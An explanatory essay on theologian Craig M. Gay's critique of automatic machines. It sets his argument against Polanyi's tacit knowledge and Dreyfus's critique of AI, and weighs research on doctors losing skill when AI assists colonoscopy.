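# Craig M. Gay on AI, embodiment and what machines cannot replicate in persons

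## Craig Gay and his argument about machines

Craig M. Gay is professor of interdisciplinary studies at Regent College, a Christian graduate school in Vancouver, Canada. He draws on sociology, theology and philosophy, and most of his books are about how modern institutions, especially the market, affect people. In *Modern Technology and the Human Future* (2018), his fullest treatment of technology, Gay argues that machines that run by themselves are drawing people away from ordinary bodily life, and that a mistaken view of nature and persons underlies this development. The book treats AI as one of several kinds of automation. Other writers have since applied his argument to AI, so it helps to distinguish his claims from theirs.

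In his early years, before he criticised the computer industry, Gay worked in Silicon Valley for his father's technology start-up, as Alden Bass recounts in *A Review of Modern Technology and the Human Future*. (Bass also places Gay at Regent University in Virginia, which is a different institution from Regent College.) Gay took his doctorate at Boston University under Peter Berger, a sociologist of religion and modernity. David Gill, reviewing *Modern Technology and the Human Future*, finds the book's basic challenge in Berger's remark that modern people assume they can turn every human problem into a technical one, and that if a technique doesn't exist, somebody will have to invent it.

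Gay's earlier books lead up to his argument about machines. *With Liberty and Justice for Whom?* (1991) covers the evangelical debate over capitalism, *Cash Values* (2003) covers money and the loss of meaning, and *Dialogue, Catalogue and Monologue* (2008) covers personal and impersonal ways of using words. *The Way of the (Modern) World* (1998) traces the triumph of technical manipulation back to the philosopher René Descartes, according to the summary in the Theopolis Institute's *Word and World* (2006). Gay is an ordained Anglican deacon, and Regent College's page *Craig M. Gay* lists a course on technology, wilderness and creation among his courses.

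### The argument of the 2018 book

Gay begins *Modern Technology and the Human Future* with writing, a technology he admires. In the first chapter he follows the historian Walter Ong's account of its effects. The phonetic alphabet seems to have arisen among Semitic peoples around 1500 BC as a way of keeping track of trade. It let people put their thoughts outside themselves and look at them. People who read or write step back for a while from the flow of events, and by stepping back they gain a richer inner life and a clearer sense of being one person among others. Gay thinks mature love requires this sort of responsible agency, and he believes the purpose of human life is to love God and neighbour. He therefore judges a technology by whether it helps people become more themselves and more engaged with each other, with the world and with God.

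Writing is a little awkward as an example for Gay. It pulled people out of their immersion in nature, and the philosopher David Abram, whom Gay cites, regrets it for that reason. If Gay can still approve of writing, then distance from immediate bodily experience is not enough to condemn a technology. Bass asks whether digital technology might do for people what the alphabet did. To answer no, Gay needs to show that the alphabet and the computer differ in kind.

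He finds one in a distinction between tools and machines, which Bass credits to Romano Guardini, a Catholic priest and philosopher. A person uses a tool for their own purpose, and the work stops when the person stops. An automatic machine runs by itself once somebody has set it up, and its makers intend it to replace human choice and action as far as possible. A chisel is clearly a tool and an unattended production line a machine, but many devices, such as a power drill or a car with cruise control, fall in between. The distinction therefore works best as a scale of how much choosing and doing is left to the person.

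Gay sees several kinds of harm at the automatic end of the scale. Eddy Wu, in *Reading Religion* (2022), lists the main ones: habits of speed and efficiency displace slow, deliberate thought; many people may lose their jobs; and private life shrinks. Gay thinks the owners of obedient machines are harmed too, and compares them to slave masters, whom slavery dehumanises nearly as much as it does the slaves.

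Gay thinks people have resisted modern technology so little, despite the damage it does, mainly because it is bound up with their economic interests, as Jackson Watts explains in the Helwys Society Forum's *Modern Technology and the Human Future*. Investors want a return, and a machine that replaces paid labour can produce one whether or not it improves anybody's life. Development therefore tends towards "more", without any further purpose. Gay describes the result in terms borrowed from physics, saying that technology has *momentum*, the force it has gathered over the past 150 years or so, and *inertia*, a settled direction towards the automatic. In an interview with the film teacher John Bucher, *Technology and the Human Future* (2019), he gave an example from his own profession. Online degrees let a college hire fewer teachers and do without much of a campus. Gay, who had been an administrator,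 said he understood the pressure to offer them but urged colleges not to give up on meeting face to face.

Profit may explain the pace of all this, but not why so many people see the outcome as progress. Gay attributes that to what he calls the mechanical world picture, the habit of seeing nature, including human beings, as a vast mechanism, more complicated than the machines people build but of the same kind. People who see the world this way tend to regard the body as a set of limitations that better technology should remove. In a February 2019 talk, *Tech Not Neutral #1*, Gay traced this habit back through Western thought.

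Gay starts in the seventeenth century with Descartes, who taught that nature consists of bits of matter that take up space and collide. On this view, colours, sounds and tastes are only products of those collisions, which mathematics can describe. People can predict, and perhaps control, what they can describe in this way. Descartes exempted the thinking mind from the mechanism, so his physics does not yet give a mechanical picture of persons. To get there, Gay draws on C. S. Lewis, who observed that investigators used the same method to remove gods, and then colours and smells, from their account of the world, and eventually applied it to themselves and explained away their own minds as well.

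Gay looks further back than Descartes, to the Protestant Reformation. He relies on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who argued that Calvinists gave a religious meaning to treating worldly things as instruments, which believers were to use without becoming absorbed in them. When the faith weakened, people kept treating things as instruments. Gay then goes back to the theologians of the late Middle Ages and nominalism, the doctrine that only individual things are real and that general kinds, such as "oak" or "human being", are names people give them. He passes over the details in the talk, but the connection with technology is roughly that if things have no common nature that settles what they are for, people may decide for themselves what to do with them, and nature becomes raw material.

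The last is the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who thought the tendency went back to Plato. He contrasted a windmill, which turns only while the wind blows and stores no energy, with modern technology, which unlocks energy and stockpiles it. He thought that people with a modern outlook see everything as stock ready for use, and Gay points to the phrase "human resources" as a sign that they now see people this way too.

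Gay traces one habit of mind through a long history, and the parts do not fit together perfectly. If Plato already had this outlook, then Calvin and the nominalists explain less than they seem to, and an outlook more than two thousand years old cannot by itself account for machines that appeared in the last two or three centuries. Gay grants that the attitude has several sources and that science has only recently given it its power. A bigger difficulty is that this kind of history cannot show that the mechanical picture is false. Gay's reason for thinking it false is theological. In a review of *Modern Technology and the Human Future*, James Bradley (2019) describes the choice as between a universe that is fundamentally personal, because a personal God made it, and one that is an impersonal machine. Readers who do not believe in such a God can still take seriously what Gay says about money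 and about how machines affect their users, since anyone can investigate those matters.

Gay concludes cautiously that if automatic machines go on developing in their present direction, they will probably take more away from people's everyday bodily life than they add to it. This is a claim about a tendency, so one helpful machine would not refute it, though a general change of direction would. As a cure, he proposes a change of mind grounded in the incarnation, the Christian doctrine that God the Son became a human being with a human body. He also gives some practical advice, such as taking stock of where the devices in a home are and what part they play there. He resists the common reply that people will adapt. Their ability to adapt does not show that they should, and in an interview that Mars Hill Audio (2020) summarises, he asked why people should adapt to technology and not the other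 way round.

Gay is not a Luddite. Gill reports that he rejects the label, and Gay himself writes that the trouble does not lie with "technology per se". In a personal conclusion to the book, he describes his pleasure in high-performance bicycles. The example fits his argument fairly well, since these are advanced machines that depend on a person to pedal them.

### What Gay has said about AI

Gay has made few direct remarks on AI. The clearest come from the 2019 interview, in which Bucher raised the worries of Bill Gates, Elon Musk and other technology leaders. Gay answered that their caution was "consonant with Christian insight", and that it was probably unwise to push AI too far, because nobody can foresee the consequences. He argued from Genesis 3, where God curses the ground after the first humans disobey. Gay takes the ground to stand for human labour, and reads the curse to mean that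 work remains good and necessary but unintended consequences will frustrate it, and that larger actions will have larger unintended consequences.

The last step goes beyond the text of Genesis, and Gay offers no separate argument for it. It is plausible enough anyway, because a change that reaches millions of people can go wrong in more ways than one that reaches ten. But the principle is very general. Gay applies it to good actions as well as bad ones, so it covers a vaccination campaign as much as an AI system, and it provides no way to judge how far is too far. At most it supports taking smaller steps and watching the results closely. It is also unconnected to the rest of his case, since it doesn't depend on bodies or on doubts about whether machines can think. Releasing a more capable AI is a larger action, so under this principle it requires more caution.

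Gay appears to have published nothing on AI since 2022, but he spoke about it in March 2026 at Regent College's *2026 Laing Lectures* on AI and ethics. The lecturer was Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame. Gay gave the response to Sullivan's first lecture, which St Barnabas Church's notice *Save to your Calendar* (2026) advertised as part of a later screening. The response seems to exist only as a recording. Regent College's *Meghan Sullivan and the DELTA Framework* (2026) lists the five parts of Sullivan's framework as dignity, embodiment, love, transcendence and agency. Embodiment is close to Gay's interests, but the framework is Sullivan's and should not be attributed to Gay.

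Wu complains that the 2018 book says little about AI, and warns that readers who come to it for a critique of AI "may be sorely disappointed", because Gay mentions AI mainly as something that adds to a wider worry about automation. Wu also credits Gay for this breadth, since many Christian books on technology deal with particular AI systems and go over the same few issues. Wu has a point. A close study of the AI of 2018 would be of mostly historical interest by now, whereas a question about what happens to people when machines take over their choices can be put to systems that Gay had never seen. In *How Doomed Are We?*, a panel discussion among theological librarians, Schmersal, Graham and Beard take up Gay's question whether current technologies help people become more themselves. They suggest that AI differs from books, which store what people know, and from the internet, which helps them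 find it, because AI seems to bypass the process of thinking.

Because Gay's distinction between tools and automatic machines is general, he leaves the hard cases to others. A chatbot that answers one question and waits for the next is in some ways like a tool, while a software agent that takes an assignment and returns the finished work is much closer to an automatic machine. The same model may serve as either, depending on what its user asks of it, so Gay's distinction does not settle in advance which it is.

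### Three claims about what machines lack

In discussions of Gay's theme, it is easy to confuse denials of several different claims about machines. The *information-processing view of mind* holds that thinking consists of operations on symbols or data, no matter what carries them out, whether brain cells or silicon chips. *Strong AI* is the philosopher John Searle's term for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. Anyone who accepts the information-processing view has good reason to accept strong AI too, since a computer that performs the right operations would then be thinking. Someone who rejects both may still believe that computers can do almost anything people do, because how well a machine performs is a separate question from whether it has a mind.

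Critics of AI may make any of three claims. The *capability claim* is that machines cannot perform some task that people can. The *understanding claim* is that machines may perform the task but do not know or understand as people do. The *personhood claim* is that machines are not persons, however well they perform.

An example from Schmersal and colleagues helps separate the claims about capability, understanding and personhood. They note that a calculator can work out that you owe $7,000 in taxes, while an accountant can understand why the news might be unsettling. The claim that machines lack the capability has long been false for this piece of arithmetic, but the claim that they lack understanding is still true of the calculator, which has no grasp of debt or worry. If a program could prepare the whole return, notice that the client was upset and explain the options kindly, whether it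 understood the client's position would be open to argument. Even if it did, there would still be the question of personhood, which is whether the program is somebody who could be wronged or could answer for a mistake in the return. Someone can also be a person without the capability or the understanding. A newborn baby cannot add and has no idea what a tax is, yet hardly anyone would conclude that the baby is not a person.

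Gay is most firmly committed to the personhood claim, since he objects that the mechanical world picture makes people differ from machines only in complexity and scale. The understanding claim depends on an account of what knowing is, such as Michael Polanyi's theory of tacit knowledge, the knowledge people rely on but cannot fully put into words. Gay hardly needs the capability claim. In the 2019 interview he supposes that the new systems for medical diagnosis are very good, and objects to them anyway. His fear that machines will displace human skill also assumes that they work, because people don't give up a skill to a machine that does the job badly.

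In a survey published in Regent College's *Thinking About AI, Part 2* (2026), Gay's colleague Jens Zimmermann, a professor of theology, said that AI is not intelligent and never will be. He said he therefore has no apocalyptic fears of supercomputers taking over, though he does fear what people will do with AI in war, courts and schools. The inference does not hold as it stands, because it draws a conclusion about capability from a version of the understanding claim. A machine with no intellect might still be able to do a great deal, including damage.

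## Whether human knowing is information processing

Gay says more about the attitude people bring to knowing than about how knowing works. In his 2019 talk, he drew on Heidegger's idea that modern science interrogates nature and accepts only regular, repeatable and mathematical answers. He then turned to the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber, who distinguished treating something as an "It", to observe and use, from addressing it as a "Thou", which can answer back. Gay thinks this distinction matters for self-knowledge. In his view, people see themselves only as reflected in their dealings with others and with their surroundings, so anyone who treats everything as an object ends up with a stunted picture of themselves.

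A defender of the information-processing view could accept nearly all of this. People may well learn who they are from one another, and that learning may still consist of operations on data in their brains. To show otherwise, Gay would need a theory of knowledge, and he does not offer one in the talk. In the 2018 book he writes of the human way of "being-in-the-world", Heidegger's phrase, which links him with phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes experience as people live it. But Michael Polanyi's theory would help him most. Gay does not mention Polanyi in the talk, and Bass does not name Polanyi among the sources for the book's key ideas (Lewis Mumford, Albert Borgmann, Heidegger, Jacques Ellul and Guardini). The case that follows is therefore Polanyi's, and Gay may not accept all of it.

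The two men do oppose the same outlook. In a review of the book *Tacit Knowledge*, the philosopher Esther Meek (2013) connects the modern ideal of knowledge that people can calculate and codify with the wish to master nature. Gay finds much the same wish behind the mechanical world picture.

### Polanyi's theory of tacit knowledge

Polanyi trained as a doctor in Budapest and became a leading physical chemist before he turned to philosophy. *Knowing your robot* (Héder, 2026) describes Polanyi's 1935 visit to the Soviet Union, where the Communist theorist Nikolai Bukharin told him that pure science was a bourgeois pastime and that scientists should work to the five-year plan. Polanyi wanted to defend the freedom of research, and for that he needed an account of how scientists discover things. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he explained his conclusion that there are no rules for finding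 a good idea in science, and no firm rules for deciding when the evidence has refuted it. He instead modelled scientific discovery on ordinary perception.

When you move your hand in front of your face, its image in your eye keeps changing in size, shape and colour, yet you see one unchanging hand. You do this by relying on many clues at the edge of your field of vision, in your eye muscles and in your inner ear. If you look at a finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper, the finger seems to swell as it comes nearer, because the paper hides the surroundings that normally keep its apparent size steady. Polanyi called your awareness of the clues *subsidiary* and your awareness of the hand *focal*. Tacit knowing is attending from the clues to the whole that they make up together.

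A clue stops working when you focus on it. A word loses its meaning when you repeat it several times while listening to its sound, and a pianist who concentrates on his fingers may be unable to play. Skilled people therefore give poor accounts of their own skill, because they can't inspect the clues while relying on them. They cannot experience some clues, such as the tension of the eye muscles, separately at all.

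Polanyi's idea of *indwelling* comes from the same structure. Someone feeling their way in the dark with a stick at first notices only jerks against their palm. With practice, the jerks fade and the person feels the ground at the far end of the stick. They now rely on the stick the way they rely on their hand, as part of themselves, while attending to something else. Polanyi thought people dwell in their words and theories in this way too.

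Knowing requires personal commitment because the knower can't check everything beforehand. Medical students struggle for weeks to make out true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. The teacher can name what is there, but each student has to find the pattern for themselves, and afterwards can't fully explain it to the next student. A student who sees a scar in the shadows is also claiming that the scar is real, that other doctors could find it, and that it may have effects nobody has thought of yet. The student may be mistaken but has to stand by the judgement anyway. Polanyi's aim in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), as quoted in an article in Comment, was to reach a frame of mind in which he could hold firmly to his beliefs while knowing that they might be false.

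### The bicycle

Polanyi's best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to fall to the left steers to the left, and the resulting curve tends to push the bicycle upright again. In a steady turn the tipping effect of gravity and the righting effect of the curve cancel out. If θ is the angle of lean from the vertical, v the speed, r the radius of the turn and g the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²), this happens when

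r = v² / (g tan θ).

At a lean of 10°, the radius is about 14 metres at a speed of 5 metres per second and 3.6 metres at 2.5 metres per second. Halving the speed cuts the radius to a quarter, so a slow cyclist has to turn much more sharply to correct the same lean. In Polanyi's simpler version, the radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle, which is nearly the same when the angle is small.

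Hardly any cyclist could state this rule, and a beginner who had memorised it would still fall off, because they would have to estimate the lean and speed, calculate the turn and move the handlebars before the bicycle tipped any further. Polanyi concluded that such knowledge is "ineffectual, unless known tacitly".

The example shows that cyclists don't need to know the rule and that the rule alone doesn't help them. But the brain might still carry out an equivalent calculation without the rider being aware of it, and an engineer could certainly program something like it into a motor that steers a riderless bicycle. Much of the argument about AI is over whether people's inability to put what they know into words is evidence that a machine can't compute it.

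### Merleau-Ponty and Dreyfus on skill

The phenomenologists tried to close this gap by arguing that skill doesn't consist of following rules, even hidden ones. Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French philosopher who wrote in the 1940s and 1950s, gave the example of good typists, who know with their hands where the letters are but may be unable to say which key is next to which. He thought the body has its own way of aiming at things before any thought about them. According to Charles Lowney (2026) in *The Rise of the Machine*, Charles Taylor and the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later argued that thinking about things builds on this bodily aim.

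Dreyfus used these ideas against AI research in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). A rule doesn't specify when to apply it. "Keep two seconds behind the car in front" is good advice until another car needs to merge or an ambulance comes up behind, and these exceptions have exceptions. If a driver needed another rule to decide when to apply each rule, the series would never end. Dreyfus thought the series ends for people because they have bodies and needs and are already involved in a situation where some things matter to them and most do not.

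This was a very good criticism of programmers who tried to write down common sense as a list of rules, and many of their projects ran into the trouble he described. It has less force against the idea that the brain processes information in some other way. The series of rules is endless only if something has to interpret each rule before acting on it, and a nerve cell fires or doesn't without interpreting anything. Dreyfus also claimed that computers could never drive cars, because nobody could spell out the skill in the explicit instructions that computers need. Self-driving cars now drive in traffic. Lowney says that Dreyfus was "not really" wrong, because the skills he picked out are real and important. They are, but Dreyfus was still wrong about what machines could do.

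### An argument against strong AI, premise by premise

Together, these ideas yield an argument against strong AI:

1. Explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge.
2. Tacit knowledge requires a body and a committed knower.
3. Computers handle only what is explicit.

Computers therefore do not know anything, even when their answers are right. Polanyi came close to arguing this. Héder reports that Polanyi dismissed Alan Turing's question of whether machines can think, and considered it a logical fallacy to equate the operations of a formal deductive system with those of a mind.

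Polanyi supports the first premise with the case of a person who memorizes a driving manual without having seen a car. The learner still has to match the words to the pedals and levers, and a second manual explaining the first would leave the same work to do. As the learner improves, they rely less on the text and more on skill. The sociologist Harry Collins accepts only part of this. He divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. The first passes from master to apprentice, but somebody could write it down with enough effort. The second is bodily skill, which Collins thinks science can in principle describe in full, and he takes a machine that performs the skill as proof. He thinks only the third kind resists such description. It is the knowledge people have as members of a society, such as the knowledge that a martial artist does not win by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat.

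Collins is right that a cyclist's inability to explain how to ride doesn't mean nobody can explain it. But even a complete description of the cyclist's nerves and muscles would need a reader who understood it, and it would not keep that reader upright on a bicycle. The first premise therefore holds for human beings, but it is less clear whether it holds for machines. A calculator applies the rules of arithmetic without a skilled reader inside it, and people who disagree about strong AI will disagree about whether that counts as a very simple kind of knowledge.

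The third premise is weaker. It was a fair description of most programs in 1966, when programmers wrote out the steps. A neural network, the kind of system behind present-day chatbots, works differently. It has layers of simple units, joined by connections of varying strength. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output and slightly adjusts the strengths to reduce the error, repeating this over a very large number of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting skill, and usually nobody can work it out by inspecting the finished network. This is quite close to Polanyi's account of the medical students, who also learned from cases and could not say exactly what they had learned. Lowney compares the network's inputs to clues, its output to their joint meaning, and the hidden layers in between to the part that the knower cannot specify.

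Collins objects that such a network runs on an ordinary digital computer, so every step is explicit arithmetic. That is true, but if listing the strengths of a network's connections makes its skill explicit, then a sufficiently detailed map of a cyclist's brain would make the cyclist's skill explicit too, and nobody would say that it does. Héder adds that program code expresses what the programmer knows, and compares the claim that a robot follows explicit instructions to the claim that an insect follows the instructions in its DNA. He thinks people who argue this way confuse the computer, which is a physical object, with the mathematical model they use to describe it.

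If Héder is right that the physical machine matters and the program is only a description of it, then strong AI has a problem too, though he does not draw this conclusion. Its defenders hold that the right program is enough for a mind, whatever it runs on. Héder's own defense of the idea that machines can know does not need the information-processing view.

The success of neural networks also does not show that human knowing is information processing. A model can share some features of its original and lack others. Lowney's example is a person who swings a stone on a string to show how the earth goes round the sun, where the motion is similar but has a different cause. The networks do remove a reason for thinking that the view must be false. Polanyi's cases would be hard to explain if thinking were the manipulation of symbols by rules, but they are much easier to explain if thinking is the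 adjustment of a vast number of connections in response to experience.

Without the third premise, the argument can still succeed on the first two, provided that computers have no commitments and no body of the right sort. It then depends mostly on the second premise. Polanyi's evidence for that premise comes from creatures with bodies. It shows that human perception draws on muscles and inner ears, but not that every possible knower must have them. A robot also has a body of a kind, with cameras and motors.

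"Committed" is even harder to define. Polanyi welcomed a 1949 experiment in which Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but could not say which syllables they were. They had learned something tacitly, yet it is odd to describe them as committed to it in the way a doctor is committed to a diagnosis. Polanyi also credited animals with tacit powers, even amoebas. Defining commitment as taking responsibility for a judgement would exclude amoebas, while defining it as only acting on one's surroundings from some centre of control would include many robots.

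### The replies of Lowney and Héder

Lowney and Héder both start from Polanyi and accept that neural networks have changed the argument, but they come to different conclusions. In the conference paper *Polanyi's Relevance for the Future of Philosophy*, Lowney (2026) calls recent progress in AI "a strong validation" of Polanyi, because the systems that succeeded have the structure he described and the older rule-based ones did not. This claim is reasonable, but it is awkward for anyone who hoped to use Polanyi to show that machines would fail.

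According to Lowney, machines differ from people and animals because they lack indwelling. A network combines clues into a result, but it does not live in the clues or experience their meaning. In *The Rise of the Machine* he says that Siri and Claude probably have no inner experience. He also argues that minds and bodies are irreducible, meaning that physics alone cannot account for them. You could not tell from a full physical description of a steam engine whether it was working or broken, because that depends on what the engine is for. But he says the same of a sieve, so irreducibility cannot be what distinguishes people from machines.

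Lowney's appeal to experience has its own difficulty, because he allows that a pre-conscious form of tacit knowing goes on in quite rudimentary bodily processes. He therefore can't deny it to machines just because they are not conscious. His other criterion, that living things have interests, seems better. Food and danger matter even to an amoeba, whether or not a human is there to interpret its behaviour, while a machine gets its purposes from the people who build and use it. But Lowney also writes that networks can develop goals independently of the programmer. If they can, the remaining difference is that a living thing's goals serve to keep it alive. That may be important, but it needs a further argument to connect it with knowledge. Lowney does not rule out future machines that dwell in their clues, but he thinks they would first need suitable bodily functions and social relations.

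Héder goes further and says that autonomous robots are already tacit knowers, at least at the level of animals. They have a point where information and control come together, like the "active center" that Polanyi found in animals. They work as machines through principles that are not part of physics, and they have little or no ability to explain what they do. This last feature fits a walking robot better than a chatbot, which will explain its answers when asked, although the explanation may not match how it produced them.

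Héder thinks it would be arbitrary to deny such machines tacit knowledge because they are not biological. He proposes that people judge machines much as a zoologist judges an unfamiliar animal, by studying its body and behaviour for a long time and trusting their sense of what sort of creature it is. GPT-4, a model from 2023, struck him as inventive and very active, but also lifeless and without emotion or real experience.

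This is sensible advice for robots that move around among people. The method is riskier with chatbots, because training on human writing leads them to produce the signs from which people normally infer a mind. Héder knows that people can be fooled, and relies on access to the code to expose a fraud. But a network's code reveals little about what the network has learned, as he himself argued against those who thought that computers contain only explicit knowledge. Still, his argument shifts the burden of proof to anyone who grants tacit knowledge to an amoeba but denies it to a robot that finds its way across a crowded room.

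### What machines can already do

Polanyi held that explicit inference cannot achieve scientific discovery. Mathematics offers one test of this. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its AI systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had earned a silver-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving four of the six problems. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The answers to Olympiad problems are already known to the people who set them, but Polanyi regarded what a novice finds out unaided as a small-scale version of a scientist's discovery.

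The checking is about as explicit as a process can be. Finding a proof also requires picking promising ideas out of an enormous number of useless ones, which Polanyi attributed to tacit powers. He may still be right that no set of rules accounts for this, but machines did it here, so the result counts against the capability claim for problems like these. It bears less directly on the understanding claim. The program that checked AlphaProof's work understood nothing, so correctness doesn't prove understanding, although people ordinarily take the discovery of a deep proof as excellent evidence that the discoverer understands the subject. The result has no bearing on the personhood claim.

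Mathematics suits machines partly because a computer can check whether a proof is right. Developers can train a system very effectively when they can state what counts as success, but nobody can fully state what makes a history book good or a piece of advice wise. A follower of Polanyi might therefore expect machines to improve more slowly at such open-ended work.

Collins argued that a computer cannot tell when a writer has misspelled a word on purpose, because this takes knowledge of social life, but as Lowney notes, he granted that programmers might fix this failure with more code. Héder thinks that arguments that machines cannot do particular things are no longer true. That goes a little too far, since success at many tasks does not guarantee success at all of them. But even if progress slows, the record of such predictions, including Dreyfus's about driving, gives someone who still holds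 the capability claim a reason to say "not yet" about open-ended work, but little reason to say "never".

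## What people lose when machines do skilled work

Gay's main objection to automatic machines concerns their effect on the people who stop doing the work, so better machines would not answer it. In his 2019 interview with Bucher, he complained that much of this machinery "diminishes the capacities of most of the people that use those machines". His example was medical diagnosis. It seemed tragic to him that the new systems, however good, would leave ordinary physicians less able to diagnose disease and everyone else dependent on machinery.

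People keep a skill by using it, and a machine that does the work takes away their chances to use it, even if the machine never fails. Better machines may make the problem worse. A doctor with a mediocre system has to check its answers and stays in practice by doing so, but checking starts to seem like a waste of time when the system is excellent.

Patients depended on doctors long before there were computers. Depending on machines instead adds the new danger that nobody would be left who could tell whether the machine had gone wrong. If much of a doctor's skill is tacit, a hospital couldn't revive it later from a manual.

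### The hearth and the central heating

Gay draws his account of what machines take away largely from the philosopher Albert Borgmann. *The Difference Between Things and Devices* (Borgmann, 1984) contrasts a wood-burning stove with central heating. Before the stove gave any warmth, somebody had to fell trees, split logs and light a fire in a cold house. In the household Borgmann describes, the father cut the wood, the mother built the fire and the children kept the firebox full. The work taught them skills and gave each a place in the family, and the stove gave the house a centre.

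Central heating supplies only warmth. Borgmann calls the warmth a *commodity* and the heating plant a *device*. A device makes its commodity available instantly, everywhere, safely and easily, while hiding its machinery. Engineers can replace that machinery with something completely different, and the household will hardly notice as long as the rooms stay warm.

Borgmann regrets the loss of skill because he thinks people come to know part of the world closely by working on it. He quotes George Sturt, the last in a line of English wheelwrights, who thought that splitting timber by hand had taught him things about it that nobody could learn another way. When machines came into the shop, Sturt found the work "less interesting to the workman, although far more sure in its results". Gay sees much the same trade-off in automated diagnosis, where the commodity is a correct answer and the hidden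 practice is years of examining patients.

The stove is an imperfect comparison for medicine because the family that gives it up also enjoys the central heating, and so can judge whether the exchange was good. When a machine makes the diagnosis, the doctor loses the practice of diagnosing, while the patient, who never had it, gets the result. Borgmann also admits that people often found the work of keeping a stove a burden. He describes well what a device takes out of a household, but a family with central heating may find other things to do together, such as cooking.

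### Teaching face to face

Gay draws on Borgmann again to defend teaching in person. According to Gay, Borgmann holds that people who let technology come between them end up lonely and cut off from the wider world. Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor whom Gay also cites, studies how people live with computers and stresses that conversation is an art people learn by practising it. Looking at a screen takes up time that people could spend looking into each other's eyes. An online degree may therefore deliver the commodity (the course and the qualification) without the practice in dealing with other people that a college used to provide along the way.

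How much a student loses by studying online depends on the alternative. Someone who could have attended in person may miss a good deal, but someone who has a job and children and lives far from any college might otherwise get no degree at all. Gay allows for a similar case in The Christian Post's *Technology challenges to the Church*, where he calls virtual-reality churches a "disaster" but accepts them as a last resort for people who can't come. The same exception would cover many online students. In the 2019 interview, he offers no evidence that online students become lonelier, which researchers could check.

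### Evidence from colonoscopy

Researchers have studied the loss of medical skill most directly in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates later get fewer cancers. An AI system can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

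*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. It compares examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. With AI, the rate was 25.3%, no better than the doctors' rate before AI was introduced.

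This was a comparison of two periods, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. The doctors' workload rose, for example. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully, but the researchers couldn't check this because they had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The largest falls were at the two centres with the highest starting rates, and those rates may have been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the adjustments missed.

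Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of nearly 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the prompts become less motivated and less focused without them. That would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, and attention may recover.

A Norwegian trial gives some support to this idea. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. In the three phases, the rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% for experienced doctors, and 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3% for less experienced ones. Neither group's unassisted rate changed significantly between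 the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both papers.

But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of colonoscopy experience by the last phase, and what they learned in that time could have hidden some decline.

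Other studies are more encouraging. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre for three years and found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the system. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report a gain for doctors who trained with AI and later worked without it, though the study included only six.

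Gay's claim about "most of the people" who use such machines therefore goes well beyond the evidence from colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about professional work in general, and treats the Polish study as the main field evidence for a loss of skill. But colonoscopy is a mild test of the claim, because the doctor still holds the instrument and watches the screen throughout, whereas Gay worries most about machines that take over the judgement.

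According to *Brainrot* (2026), Shen and Tamkin ran an experiment with 52 novice software engineers and found that those with AI help had a weaker grasp of the concepts and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially when they used the AI passively. They didn't finish significantly faster either. These novices failed to acquire a skill, which may matter more in the long run than an expert losing one, because every profession has to replace its experts with people who were once beginners. It is still unclear whether trainee doctors who learn with AI can later work well without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* treats this as the priority question for research.

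### What patients gain

A critic of Gay can accept that doctors will lose some skill and still think the trade worthwhile, because medicine exists for patients. One expert, in comments that the Science Media Centre published on the Polish study, summed up this side of the argument as "who cares if more cancer is identified".

There is good evidence that AI brings large gains in some fields. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women. Radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. In *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026), 81 orthopaedic physicians worked through cases alone and then, a month later, with an AI system's answers. The system alone did better than the unassisted physicians, and residents with its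 help scored 7.3% higher than experts without it.

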